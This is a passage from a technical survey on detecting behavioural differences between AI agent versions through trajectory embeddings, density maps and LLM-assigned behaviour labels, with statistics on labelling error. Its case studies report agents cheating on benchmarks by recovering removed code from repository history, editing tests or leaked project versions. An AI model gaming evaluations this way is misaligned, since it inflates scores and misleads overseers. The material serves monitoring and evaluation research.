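and the last entry of this table is the distance between the runs. If steps of the same type have distance 0 and steps of different types have distance 1, the running example gives these results:

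| Run compared with the baseline | Distance |
|---|---|
| Order change: S R T R E R X | 2 |
| Mixture change, no test: S R E R X | 1 |
| Mixture change, two tests: S R E R T R T R X | 1 |
| Argument change, affected run | distance between $r^*$ and $r$ |

All the changes are now visible, but finding them takes considerable computation. Comparing every pair among 2,000 runs of 50 steps each means filling in about five billion table entries, so a large study may have to sample pairs.

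Warping also hides repetition. The run S R E R T T T R X has distance 0 from the baseline, because one test in the baseline can match all three tests here. This is useful in robotics, where an arm may make the same movement at different speeds. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) found that, compared with matching frames by time, warping raised the similarity score by 1.2% for robot trajectories of 7 frames and by 34.1% for those of 220. For coding agents, long streaks of the same action are associated with failure, so an analyst who uses warping should also compare run lengths.

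Another option is to convert the vectors back into events. Gill and colleagues cluster the step vectors from all runs of a task and replace each step with its cluster number. The cluster numbers form an alphabet derived from the text, which n-grams and process graphs can use as usual. *Taxi* (2026) also assigns steps to clusters, using embeddings or text patterns instead of a language-model call for each step. Two populations have to share one clustering to be compared, just as they have to share one activity list when a language model writes the list. Gill and colleagues' method also puts all steps that fit no cluster into one leftover category, which could combine unrelated rare actions.

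### An encoder trained on outcomes

A general embedding model reflects whatever affects a text's meaning, including customers' names and the task's subject. Gill and colleagues trained a second network, Precog-RM, to keep the information that separates passing runs from failing ones.

It takes the step vectors from the general model and shrinks each to 128 numbers. A small transformer, a network that adjusts each vector in light of the others, processes them, and the network averages the results into one vector $z$. For each task, a few runs with known outcomes provide two reference points: $c_{\text{pass}}$, the average of the passing runs, and $c_{\text{fail}}$, the average of the failing ones. The estimated probability that a new run passes is

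$$\hat p = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - c_{\text{pass}}\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert z - c_{\text{pass}}\rVert} + e^{-\lVert z - c_{\text{fail}}\rVert}}.$$

A run at distance 1 from the passing average and 2 from the failing average gets a 0.73 probability of passing. During training, the program repeatedly picks a task, computes the two averages from four passing and four failing runs, and adjusts the network so that eight other runs land nearer the average for their actual outcome.

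The data came from three models on customer-service, function-calling and medical benchmarks, with 50 runs per task. On tasks held out from training, the network ranked a passing run above a failing run of the same task about 78% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Embedded actions and results therefore contain a good deal of information about whether a run passed.

An encoder trained this way has a serious limitation for comparing agent versions. It can place two runs that pass by different methods close together, because training never rewards separating them. If the ten runs that found the answer in the argument change all pass, the encoder may not separate them from honest passes.

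The transformer also receives no information about positions, so shuffling a run's steps leaves $z$ unchanged. Gill and colleagues tried adding positions in a preliminary experiment, but this made predictions worse. Order can still matter for success, since on one of their nine combinations of model and benchmark, a simpler method that used short sequences clearly outperformed the network.

The network worked on runs from models that were not in its training data, but on new benchmarks it did no better than a network with random weights. An encoder trained on customer-service runs would therefore need retraining before use on coding runs. The network also does not use the agent's written reasoning. Gill and colleagues found that including it did not improve the predictions, but they could test this with only one model on one benchmark.

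What an embedding captures also depends on its training goal. *ReCast* (2026), for example, trains step vectors to help locate the step that caused a failure. These vectors separated such steps from the rest better than ordinary text embeddings did.

### How Hodoscope finds differences between groups

*Hodoscope* uses general embeddings to find behaviour that nobody has defined in advance. It treats each action as a separate point and looks for regions where one group of runs has more points than the others. The groups can be different models on the same benchmark or one model under different conditions.

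The first stage removes details of the task. A language model reads each action and its result and writes two short lines, one describing the action and one giving its probable purpose. Its instructions are to leave out the names of libraries, files and functions, and to mention failures. A command that prints 21 lines of a file from the Django web framework becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", followed by a purpose such as inspecting the surrounding logic. The same action in another project should get almost the same description.

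An embedding model then turns each description into a vector of 3,072 numbers. The third stage places these vectors on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, an algorithm designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. The program duplicates points from the smaller groups before running t-SNE, so that the largest group doesn't dominate the layout, and discards the duplicates afterwards.

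Next, the program estimates how densely each group covers each part of the map. It places a small bell-shaped bump on every point of group $g$ and averages the bumps, which gives the density $\hat f_g(p)$ at any position $p$. With $K$ groups, the density difference is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p).$$

For each small region, the map subtracts the average density of the other groups from the density of the group being compared. If a region has density 0.12 for a new model and 0.02 and 0.04 for two older ones, the difference is $0.12 - 0.03 = 0.09$. The map shows positive differences in red and negative ones in blue, and a reviewer can click on any point to read the original action.

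The program can also rank the actions for review. It starts with the action where the density difference is greatest. After that, with $S$ as the set of actions already chosen and $x_i$ as the position of action $i$, it picks the action with the highest score

$$\text{score}(i) = w(\Delta_g(x_i)) \cdot \min_{j\in S}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert .$$

The weight $w$ runs from 0 to 1 and is larger where the group is overrepresented. Multiplying by the distance to the nearest chosen action keeps near-duplicates from filling the top of the list. A person then decides whether each action is a problem, since an unusual habit may be legitimate.

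### Three case studies

The developers tested *Hodoscope* on more than 63,000 actions in three comparisons. One compared 15 models on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the organisers have removed from a software project. One region of the map stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. In these actions, the agent was recovering the original code from the project's stored history, which the organisers had left accessible. Nobody had reported this flaw in the benchmark before.

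The maintainers removed the history and evaluated the affected models again.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

These scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, apart from rounding, which suggests the benchmark had 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 would then have dropped from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the others would have lost two. A second evaluation could differ by two tasks by chance, so the evidence of inflated scores is much stronger for MiniMax-M2.5. Its average running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as one would expect if it had been copying solutions before.

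The second comparison used ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared about 7,000 actions by GPT-5 on ordinary coding tasks with about 26,000 on the impossible versions. Several regions of the map stood out for the impossible tasks, and they separated different kinds of cheating, including changing the tests and writing code only to satisfy particular tests. A strict rule that counted only edits to test files matched 1.1% of the actions on impossible tasks.

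In the third comparison, the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had worked on SWE-bench in an environment that accidentally contained later versions of the projects. The researchers compared it with four other models and found a cluster of actions that consulted the project history. These were only 79 of IQuest-Coder-V1's 4,006 actions (2.0%), but they formed a prominent group on the map. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one such action and asked whether it was suspicious, Claude called it routine and recognised the problem only after they described the exploit.

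Reviewers made each discovery in less than ten minutes, after inspecting at most 12 actions. However, the reviewers were the tool's developers, and people had already reported the problems in the second and third cases. Commit0 is the strongest evidence that the method can find something new.

The cost is modest for a benchmark but not for a large deployment. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, mostly for the summaries. At the same rate, the two million calls in the *SWE-chat* data set would cost about $5,900.

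### Why a map can mislead

Text embeddings tend to group runs by task. Two different agents' runs on Django may look more alike than one agent's runs on Django and on a mathematics library. If two deployment months contain different tasks, their embeddings may differ even though the agent has not changed. Embeddings can also separate runs by writing style if a new model words its messages differently.

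*Hodoscope*'s summaries reduce this problem, and reviewers needed to inspect more actions when the developers left the summaries out. The subset-selection researchers instead removed project names, random identifiers and words such as "passed" from the text. To check the result, they trained a simple classifier to predict from a run's words whether it had passed. On their largest data set, the removal lowered accuracy only from 68.9% to 65.7%, but the classifier then relied on engineering terms such as "scope" instead of "passed". The text still contained information about the task, so giving both populations the same tasks is a better safeguard.

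Removing details can also remove the change an analyst is looking for. *Hodoscope*'s instructions exclude file names and the contents of successful results, so in the argument change, reading the answer file might get the same description as reading any other file. The exploits in the case studies were still visible after this stage because the actions were unusual. The order change could also disappear, because the summarising model receives one action at a time and only the test output could show whether the agent was reproducing a bug or checking a repair.

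The two-dimensional map introduces further errors. At most three points can all be equally far apart on a flat surface, so the map could not accurately show the distances between the five event types of the running example if their vectors were all equally different. t-SNE preserves neighbours better than long distances or relative densities, so the gap between two clusters, or the size of one, may be weak evidence about the original vectors.

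Unequal group sizes can create apparent differences too. *Hodoscope* makes the bumps narrower in larger groups, with a width proportional to $n^{-1/5}$ for $n$ actions. With 26,000 actions in one group and 7,000 in another, and the same overall spread, the bumps in the smaller group are about 1.3 times as wide. A tight cluster with the same share of actions in both groups could have a peak up to 1.7 times as high in the larger group. Sampling equal numbers of actions before estimating the densities would avoid this.

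A behaviour that occurs in a single run may form no visible cluster. One that is equally common in every group produces no difference in density between groups, however harmful it is. But one long run that repeats an action dozens of times can produce a cluster by itself, so reviewers should count the runs in each cluster as well as the actions.

The developers describe the density difference as a visual guide, not a statistical test. It has no threshold for separating a real change from sampling noise. Kernel two-sample tests can provide such a threshold for the original vectors, but they return a single number and don't show which actions differ.

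Vectors from different embedding models are not comparable, even when they have the same length, because each position in the vector has a different meaning in each model. If a provider retires an embedding model, analysts can compare last year's runs with this year's only if they saved the text and can embed it again with the new model. Changing the summarising model can also affect comparisons, since a new version might describe the same actions in different words. *Hodoscope* found the same problems about as quickly with two older models doing the summarising and embedding, so its findings can still hold when the models change.

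### Placing agents by the probabilities of their actions

Agent Behavior Maps, the method of Fujikawa and colleagues, also represent each agent as a point, but they use the probabilities that the agent's model gives to recorded actions instead of embedding text. The actions come from a set of reference runs, which any agents can have produced. At each step of these runs, the agent's harness prepares the history as it normally would, and the model computes the probability of the recorded action. The agent never has to act in the environment.

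If the reference runs contain $M$ actions, and $\ell_{i,m}$ is the logarithm of the probability that agent $i$ gives to action $m$, then the agent's coordinates are

$$z_{i,m} = \frac{\ell_{i,m} - \bar\ell_i}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where $\bar\ell_i$ is the agent's average. Suppose there are three recorded actions. Agent A gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8, and agent B gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. The distance between the agents is about 1.70. An agent that gave every action half of A's probability would have the same coordinates as A, because subtracting the average removes the overall level.

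This method compares the factors $\pi_i(a_k \mid h_k)$ from the formula for a trajectory's probability. Since all agents face the same histories, a change in the mix of tasks can't create a difference between them. In the running example, the order change would be visible after the calls S R, where the baseline agent usually edits and the changed agent usually tests. The argument change would be visible only if some reference run opened the answer file, because the method measures only actions that appear in the references.

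To test whether the distances reflect behaviour, Fujikawa and colleagues ran eight models in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each pair's distributions of runs. Estimates from the map put the 28 pairs in nearly the same order as the measured divergences (rank correlation 0.95), but were typically 7.5 times too large. The map can therefore suggest which agents are most alike, but not how far apart they are.

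A larger experiment placed 100 models on a map built from 500 reference runs, then compared the models' action sequences on other tasks. In ALFWorld, each model's sequences were 0.88 standard deviations more similar to those of its five nearest neighbours on the map than to those of the remaining models. For the five models closest in size, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations. Part of the similarity remained after the researchers controlled for success rates and size. The pattern was weaker in the other three environments, and each comparison used only one run per task.

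The map can also show the effect of a harness change as a movement from one point to another. On a customer-service benchmark, adding the movements for two separate changes predicted the direction of their combined effect well, with a median cosine similarity of 0.90. In ALFWorld, the median similarity was 0.63, so developers cannot count on the effects of harness changes adding up in every environment.

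The method requires the probabilities that the model assigns to text someone else supplies. Many commercial services do not return these probabilities, so Fujikawa and colleagues studied only models with publicly available weights. Text embeddings need only the logs, so an operator whose agent runs on a closed model can still use them.

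## How far can behaviour labels assigned by a language model be trusted?

An embedding places similar actions close together but does not name them, so someone has to read each cluster to work out what its actions have in common. Behaviour labels, which a language model assigns to steps or runs, do name the behaviour. They can describe things that no tool name shows, such as an agent giving up on its task, and they are easy to count, but the counts include the labelling model's mistakes.

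Analysts use language models to label behaviour in three ways. They ask a model to apply a fixed codebook to every step, to answer the same question about every run, or to propose differences between two populations of runs, which they then check on other runs.

### Applying a codebook to every step

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Act-ONOMY, a codebook, or written list of labels with their definitions. It has three levels, with 10 broad actions such as planning, reasoning and executing, 46 sub-actions, and 120 narrower categories called leaves. In one run, an agent noted that it could not start a server to test its change and would submit anyway. The remark about the server received the action "evaluating", the sub-action "evaluating without ground truth" and the leaf "recognize knowledge boundary".

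The labelling tool that comes with the codebook works in six stages:

1. It divides the log into turns, each with an observation, the agent's written thoughts and its action.
2. A language model picks out the passages that indicate a behaviour.
3. The model gives each passage an action, a sub-action and a leaf. If no sub-action or leaf fits, it can propose a new one.
4. For ambiguous passages, it consults a library of similar cases that people have already decided.
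5. The tool counts the labels, divides the run into phases and summarises each phase.
6. A report shows every label beside the passage that earned it.

The quoted passages make it possible to check a label without rereading the whole run.

Gao and colleagues built the codebook mainly from 565 sentences in 20 research papers. A language model suggested a code for each sentence, and six of the researchers reviewed the suggestions. Gao and colleagues note that papers may emphasise what agents are designed to do and leave out low-level habits that appear only in logs.

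*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of Act-ONOMY so far. It sampled 27,803 trajectories from a collection of 345,667 public ones, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B labelled all 947,383 steps. For each step, it received the previous eight steps as context, quoted up to three short passages, and assigned each passage one of the ten actions and then a sub-action. A program rejected any label outside the codebook and any quotation that did not appear word for word in the step. The quotation check prevents invented evidence, but a real quotation can still receive the wrong label.

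The labels turn each run into a sequence of label sets, because one step can contain both reasoning and planning. The methods from the earlier sections then apply. Zhao and colleagues computed 211 features from these sequences, including the share of each label, how often one label follows another, and where in the run each label occurs.

### Putting one question to every run

A codebook describes everything an agent does, but a developer often wants to know about only one behaviour. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool described in the UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, is designed for such questions. Its users write *scanners*, functions that take some part of a transcript and return a result. A scanner for missing commands can search tool outputs for an error message, but one for refusals usually needs a language model because agents phrase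 refusals in many ways.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a refusal scanner. The guide is by researchers at several institutions, including the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. In the case it describes, agents had scored unexpectedly low on a set of security challenges, and some of the logs showed them declining to take key steps. The researchers first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed others that were phrased differently.

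The researchers then wrote a question for a language model with four possible answers: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. An agent that hesitates but makes real progress counts as a partial refusal, and one that quietly avoids the task counts as an indirect refusal. The scanner reads the whole run, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. It returns a category, an explanation and references to the relevant messages. In early trials, the labelling model sometimes carried on with the security challenge instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers clarified its role in the prompt.

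The wording of the question decides which changes the analyst will notice. With a perfect labeller, three questions about the running example would give these numbers of "yes" answers per 100 runs:

| Question | Baseline | Order change | Mixture change | Argument change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent run tests? | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Does it test after its last edit? | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
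| Does it open a file that holds the expected answer? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The question "Does the agent test after its last edit?" detects the order change in every run, but "Does the agent run tests?" never detects it. Neither question detects the argument change, and the question that does would not detect the other two changes.

The second question doesn't require a language model if the alphabet already has a reliable symbol for tests, because a gapped pattern gives the same result with less computation. A language model helps when the agent tests its work through a script with an uninformative name, or when an analyst has to read a file's contents to know that it holds the answer.

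A language model can miss behaviour that is in plain view if the question is vague. This happened when *Hodoscope*'s developers asked Claude only whether an exploit was suspicious. Dubois and colleagues recommend giving the labeller the context it needs, such as a task's intended solution when it is looking for cheating, and defining every category with examples of what does and doesn't belong in it.

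### Looking for differences that nobody has defined

Codebooks and scanners only find behaviour that someone thought to describe. In open-ended discovery, a language model suggests what to look for:

1. The analyst divides each population into a discovery set and a test set.
2. A language model reads runs from both discovery sets and proposes differences, such as "version B writes a new test before it edits".
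3. The analyst merges duplicates and rewrites each proposal as a question about a single run.
4. A labeller answers the questions for the test runs, without knowing which version produced each run.
5. The analyst compares the rates and allows for the number of questions asked.

The separate test set is essential because a model that reads twenty runs of each version can nearly always find some pattern that differs between them. Checking the pattern on the same runs would only confirm that the model had read them correctly.

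*VibeCheck* (2024) uses a similar approach to compare language models. One model compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and proposes differences in tone or style, and a panel of other models scores how well each proposed difference separates the two models being compared. But researchers have tested these pipelines mostly on single responses, such as chat answers and summaries. An agent run can be hundreds of times longer, so few runs fit into one prompt, and an important difference may lie in the order of two distant steps. Good results on chat answers are therefore weak evidence that the method works on trajectories.

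Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, is made for agent logs. Dubois and colleagues credit the post that introduced it with the discovery that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. Someone would have had to know about that path already to write a scanner for it. Searches like this can find a problem worth investigating, but measuring whether it is more common in one version than another requires a defined question and a fresh set of runs.

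Evidence for a pattern can weaken when more runs are checked. Gao and colleagues noticed in a single failed run that the agent submitted without testing, then looked for this behaviour in 32 runs of the same agent. It occurred in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. If the behaviour had no connection with failure, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about a third of the time. The behaviour may be linked to failure, but these runs aren't enough to establish that.

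### Do the labels agree with a human reader?

Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B's labels with one human annotator's on 56 steps from eight runs. The table shows how many steps received each label and Cohen's kappa for that label.

| Label | Human | Language model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing | 41 | 34 | 0.25 |
| Grounding | 16 | 23 | 0.11 |
| Memory | 13 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Retrieval | 11 | 5 | 0.43 |
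| Planning | 11 | 22 | 0.22 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 18 | 0.14 |
| Evaluating | 7 | 9 | −0.16 |
| Reflecting | 6 | 2 | −0.06 |
| Deciding | 4 | 3 | 0.24 |

The overall kappa was 0.30, which is poor. "Grounding" here means exchanging information with users, tools or the environment. Each figure is imprecise because there were so few steps, and with only one human annotator, we can't tell how often the human was wrong. The test was also demanding because each annotator had to choose which passages to label before labelling them.

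Gao and colleagues report better agreement when the passages are fixed in advance. On 36 quotations, three newer models agreed with a human at a kappa of 0.66 to 0.79 for the ten broad actions. Two people who labelled 90 quotations agreed at 0.81. On the leaf labels, kappa fell to 0.27 between the two people and was 0.27 to 0.33 between human and model. A better labelling model can't fix this by itself, because people who read the same definitions don't agree on the right answer.

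The codebook's categories overlap, which makes some of these disagreements likely. Act-ONOMY lists running code under grounding, checking a result against a reference under evaluating, and carrying out a plan under executing, so all three labels are defensible when an agent runs the project's tests after an edit. Clearer rules can help. Agreement between two of the researchers rose from 0.53 on sentences from research papers to 0.87 on 20 new sentences after they discussed the unclear definitions for about an hour and a half. An analyst who cares about testing would do better to give it its own label.

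Agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. At leaf level, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with one another at 0.59 to 0.76, far more than any of them agreed with a human. The comparisons used different samples, and the model-to-model scores were probably raised by covering only passages that all three models had picked out. Models may still interpret behaviour in similar ways that differ from how people interpret it. If so, a majority vote among several models would remove errors that only one of them makes, but not the errors they share.

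### Does averaging over many runs rescue noisy labels?

Zhao and colleagues used these labels to derive broad traits of the underlying models. They kept only features that were stable between runs of the same task, consistent across tasks, and different enough between models after an adjustment for task and harness. Of the 211 label-based features, 31 passed. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that explain why many features rise and fall together.

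This gave two functional factors, which account for 78% of the variation in the 31 features. A *planful* model writes what it will do next at almost every step. A *deliberate* model spends much of each step analysing what it has just seen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful of the 80 models, and GPT-5.1 was the least. Four more factors, called *talkative*, *responsible*, *energetic* and *absolutist*, describe writing style. They come from a program that counts words in fixed categories, so the labelling model's errors don't affect them.

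The two functional factors depend mostly on the planning and reasoning labels. In the human comparison, the language model assigned each at least twice as often as the human did, with kappas of 0.22 and 0.14. It is therefore unclear whether traits built on these labels are meaningful.

It depends on the kind of error. Suppose a behaviour truly occurs in a share $p$ of runs. Call the labeller's chance of flagging a run that has the behaviour its *sensitivity*, $Se$, and its chance of leaving a run without the behaviour unflagged its *specificity*, $Sp$. The expected share of flagged runs is

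$$q = p \cdot Se + (1-p)(1-Sp).$$

The observed share varies randomly around $q$, and this variation shrinks as the number of runs grows. If 5% of runs are flagged on average, the typical deviation is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.2 with 10,000. But the share converges on $q$ even when $q$ differs from $p$. For example, if the behaviour never occurs and specificity is 0.95, the observed share over 10,000 runs will still be close to 5%.

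The memory label is an extreme case. The human marked memory operations in 13 of the 56 steps, and the language model marked none. If the human was right, labelling more steps with the same model would not correct the error.

Zhao and colleagues tested stability by splitting each model's runs on a task into two random halves and comparing the averages. Reliability was 0.96 for both the planning share and the reasoning share, where 1 is perfect, so averaging had removed most of the random error. But a labeller that mistakes the same kind of sentence for planning in both halves would also score highly. They also left out each type of task in turn and found nearly the same two factors every time, but this check has the same limitation because all the labels still came from one model.

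A systematic error does less damage if it affects every agent equally. Labelling too many steps as planning would then shift the scores and might compress the differences between agents, but it would not change their order. The error is more serious if it depends on how a model writes or on how much of its reasoning the log contains. OpenAI does not release the full reasoning of its commercial reasoning models, and almost all OpenAI models scored below average on planfulness. Some of them may plan in text that was missing from the logs. Missing text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models also scored low.

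Comparing the factors with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire doesn't establish whether the labels can be trusted. Planfulness correlated at only 0.12 with self-reported conscientiousness. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models describe themselves differently from how they behave, but for the functional factors, the correlation could also be low because the labels measure something other than planning.

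Gao and colleagues found similar stability in the label profiles of three agents. The median Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.06 to 0.07 between separate samples of 25 runs from the same agent, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 between agents. Three labelling models also ranked the ten actions in nearly the same order, so the broad profile doesn't depend much on the labelling model. But one agent solved mathematics problems and the other two repaired software, which is a much larger difference than a developer would expect between two versions of the same product.

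### Finding the argument change with imperfect labels

The argument change is a good test for labels because it affects few runs and leaves the sequence of tools unchanged. Suppose a fairly good scanner checks whether the agent opened a file that holds the expected answer, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 (both figures are invented).

In the 100 baseline runs, the agent never opened the file, so all the flags are false, and there should be about $100 \times 0.05 = 5$ of them. In the changed population, the scanner should catch 8 of the 10 runs where the agent opened the file and wrongly flag 4.5 of the other 90, so more than a third of the 12.5 expected flags are false.

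The true gap of 10 percentage points has shrunk to 7.5. In general, if both populations have the same error rates,

$$q_B - q_A = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_B - p_A),$$

and here the factor in front is 0.75. Solving the formula for $q$ gives a correction for each population, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

The corrected rate is $(0.05 + 0.95 - 1)/0.75 = 0$ for the baseline and $(0.125 + 0.95 - 1)/0.75 = 0.10$ for the changed population, which match the true rates of 0% and 10%.

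Correcting the rates for labelling errors doesn't recover the lost evidence. With perfect labels, the counts would be 0 and 10, and Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.0015, so a gap that large would be very unlikely if the agent had not changed. With the noisy labels, the expected counts are 5 and 12.5, and a normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.06, which many analysts would not accept as evidence of a change. (Real counts are whole numbers, and Fisher's test gives about 0.08 for 5 against 13 and 0.13 for 5 against 12.) Dividing both rates by 0.75 increases the estimated difference and its uncertainty by the same factor. Matching the strength of the evidence from perfect labels would take about 300 runs per version instead of 100.

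For rare behaviour, false alarms do more harm than missed cases. Raising the sensitivity from 0.80 to 1 would eliminate missed cases and lower the approximate p-value from 0.06 to 0.02. Raising the specificity from 0.95 to 1 instead would eliminate false alarms and lower the p-value to 0.004.

False alarms also accumulate when an analyst labels each step and flags a run if any of its steps is flagged. If a labeller wrongly flags 1% of steps and its errors are independent, about 39% of clean 50-step runs will contain at least one false flag. A step-level specificity of 0.99 is therefore far too low for this purpose. The analyst can avoid some of these errors by checking each flagged step a second time, or by asking the labeller a single question about the whole run.

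### When the errors differ between versions

The correction requires knowing the sensitivity and specificity for each population. Analysts usually estimate them once, on older runs, and apply them to both versions, which can fail badly.

Suppose that neither version ever opens the answer file, but the new one often writes about "expected output" while reading ordinary test files. The scanner mistakes some of these remarks for cheating, and its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90. It now flags 10 runs of the new version and 5 of the old. With the old error rates, the correction turns the 10 flags into a cheating rate of

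$$\frac{0.10 + 0.95 - 1}{0.75} \approx 6.7\%,$$

although the true rate is 0.

The error can also hide a real change. If the new version does open the file in ten runs but no longer mentions it, the scanner's sensitivity might fall from 0.80 to 0.30. The scanner would then flag about 7.5 runs, and the corrected rate would be 3.3% instead of the true 10%. More data would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the error.

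A new agent version can affect a labeller in other ways. Dubois and colleagues warn that language-model graders can favour longer outputs and outputs from models similar to themselves. Labellers also struggle with long transcripts, so they may miss more of the behaviour of a version that produces longer runs. A codebook written for older agents can also go out of date.

The remedy is to check labels by hand in both populations and estimate the error rates separately, but this takes many runs. If a scanner leaves 95 of 100 clean runs unflagged, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity is about 0.89 to 0.98. Across that range, the corrected rate for the changed population in the example varies from about 2% to 13%. The difference between the two populations stays between 10 and 11 percentage points, but only if the scanner has the same specificity on both. Checking whether it does also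 takes many runs, since distinguishing a specificity of 0.95 from one of 0.90 requires several hundred hand-checked runs from each version.

### Building a validation set

Dubois and colleagues recommend validating a scanner by running it, sampling from every category of its output, and comparing its labels with correct labels from people. The sample should include runs the scanner did not flag, because any cases it missed will be among them. Ideally, the labellers shouldn't know what the scanner returned or what result the researchers expect. One careful labeller may be enough for an objective question, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but a subjective question, such as whether an answer was harmful, needs several.

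Sampling by the scanner's output makes good use of the readers' time, but the analyst has to reweight the results. Suppose 10% of 1,000 runs have the behaviour, and the scanner has the same sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95. It flags 125 runs, 80 of them correctly, and misses 20 cases among the other 875. If people check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs, they should find about 64 real cases in the first group and 2 in the second. Without weights, these counts give a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of about 73%. Scaling each group back to its true size gives the correct sensitivity, $80/(80+20) = 80\%$, and the correct specificity, 95%.

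The refusal scanner in the guide chose the right one of four categories for 99.0% of the 400 samples in its validation set. For detecting whether there was any refusal, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines the share of refusals that are flagged with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. This shows that a language model can label a clear behaviour accurately. But a single researcher supplied the labels that the scanner was checked against. The guide also describes refusals as relatively objective, so subtler behaviours could be much harder to label.

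After seeing the results, the researchers widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task by claiming it can't be solved, then compared the scanner with the validation set again. Such revisions are sensible, but they can change the correct answer for some runs, so people may have to relabel them. A scanner also tends to score too high on a set that guided its revision, so a fresh sample gives a fairer score. A new labelling model also needs to be tested on a fresh sample, because it may apply the same instructions differently.

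Large studies differ in how thoroughly they check these labels. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of agents, examined its logs using rubrics (written definitions of the behaviour to look for), and Dubois and colleagues cite it as an example of human validation. The UK AI Security Institute's study of 6,390 hacking attempts used language-model scans on only a subset of its transcripts and accepted the results without validating them. The scanner read one message at a time and chose from a fixed set of statements, such as a claim that the task can't be solved.

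Some of the study's findings don't depend on those scans alone, because simple counts and text searches also support them. For one model, a keyword search found the same refusal sentence in 30% of transcripts. About 30% of its transcripts were also unusually long, at around 800 messages, and nearly all of the agent's messages in them were refusals. The model used the answer-submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, often to enter a refusal.

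The evidence is less direct for softer forms of giving up, such as claiming that the task is unsolvable or asking for more information. The scan found such statements in 20–60% of messages from three older models. All three also wrote many messages without calling a tool, which is consistent with the labels. But an agent can also stop calling tools because it is confused about the format, so the missing calls don't confirm the exact percentages, which depend on a scanner whose error rates nobody measured.

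## Which changes does each representation reveal or miss?

Labels capture only what the labeller was asked about, and the other representations also miss some changes. The table compares the representations on the three changes in the running example, assuming that all event categories and labels are correct.

| Representation | Order change | Mixture change | Argument change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled histogram | no | no | no |
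| One histogram per run | no | yes | no |
| Pooled bigrams or directly-follows graph | no | no | no |
| Pooled trigrams | yes | yes | no |
| Variants | yes | yes | no |
| Average embedding of each run | only through the text of the test results | yes | weakly |
| Path of step embeddings | yes | yes | yes, if the file's text stands out |
| Well-worded label | yes | yes | yes, with a separate question |

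A representation reveals the order change only if it keeps enough of the sequence to show whether the edit or the test came first. Keeping the runs separate helps reveal the mixture change. Detecting the argument change requires some trace of the file's name or contents, and event categories discard both.

These are separate kinds of information, so the rows can't be ranked from weak to strong. One histogram per run contains no order information, but it reveals the mixture change, which pooled bigrams miss. Pooled trigrams also reveal it, but only because a single read separates the main actions in this example. With two reads between them, pooled trigrams would miss both the order change and the mixture change.

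A "no" is also more conclusive than a "yes", because collecting more runs can't make the change detectable. A "yes" means only that the representation preserves some difference, which ordinary variation between runs may still hide. This happens with variants when nearly every run follows its own sequence.

An analyst can combine several rows. A histogram for each run, a check for whether a test ran after the last edit, and a list of opened files would together reveal all three changes with little computation. This combination is easy to choose here because the analyst knows the changes in advance.

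### Four standards for judging a representation

Real runs come without a list of what changed, so researchers need some other way to tell whether a representation is any good. They usually ask whether it

- predicts which runs succeed,
- identifies the model that produced a run,
- leads a reviewer to a problem that somebody already knows about, or
- recovers a change that the researchers made on purpose.

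A representation can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose two versions of an agent each solve 70 of 100 tasks, and an analyst records two features of every run.

| Feature | Version A, solved | Version A, failed | Version B, solved | Version B, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the file that contains the bug | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 |
| Tests after the last edit | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 0 of 30 |

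Whether a run edited the right file perfectly predicts success but doesn't distinguish the versions, so an analyst who kept only the best predictor of success would miss the change in order. Whether the run tested after its last edit identifies the version every time, though it doesn't help predict success.

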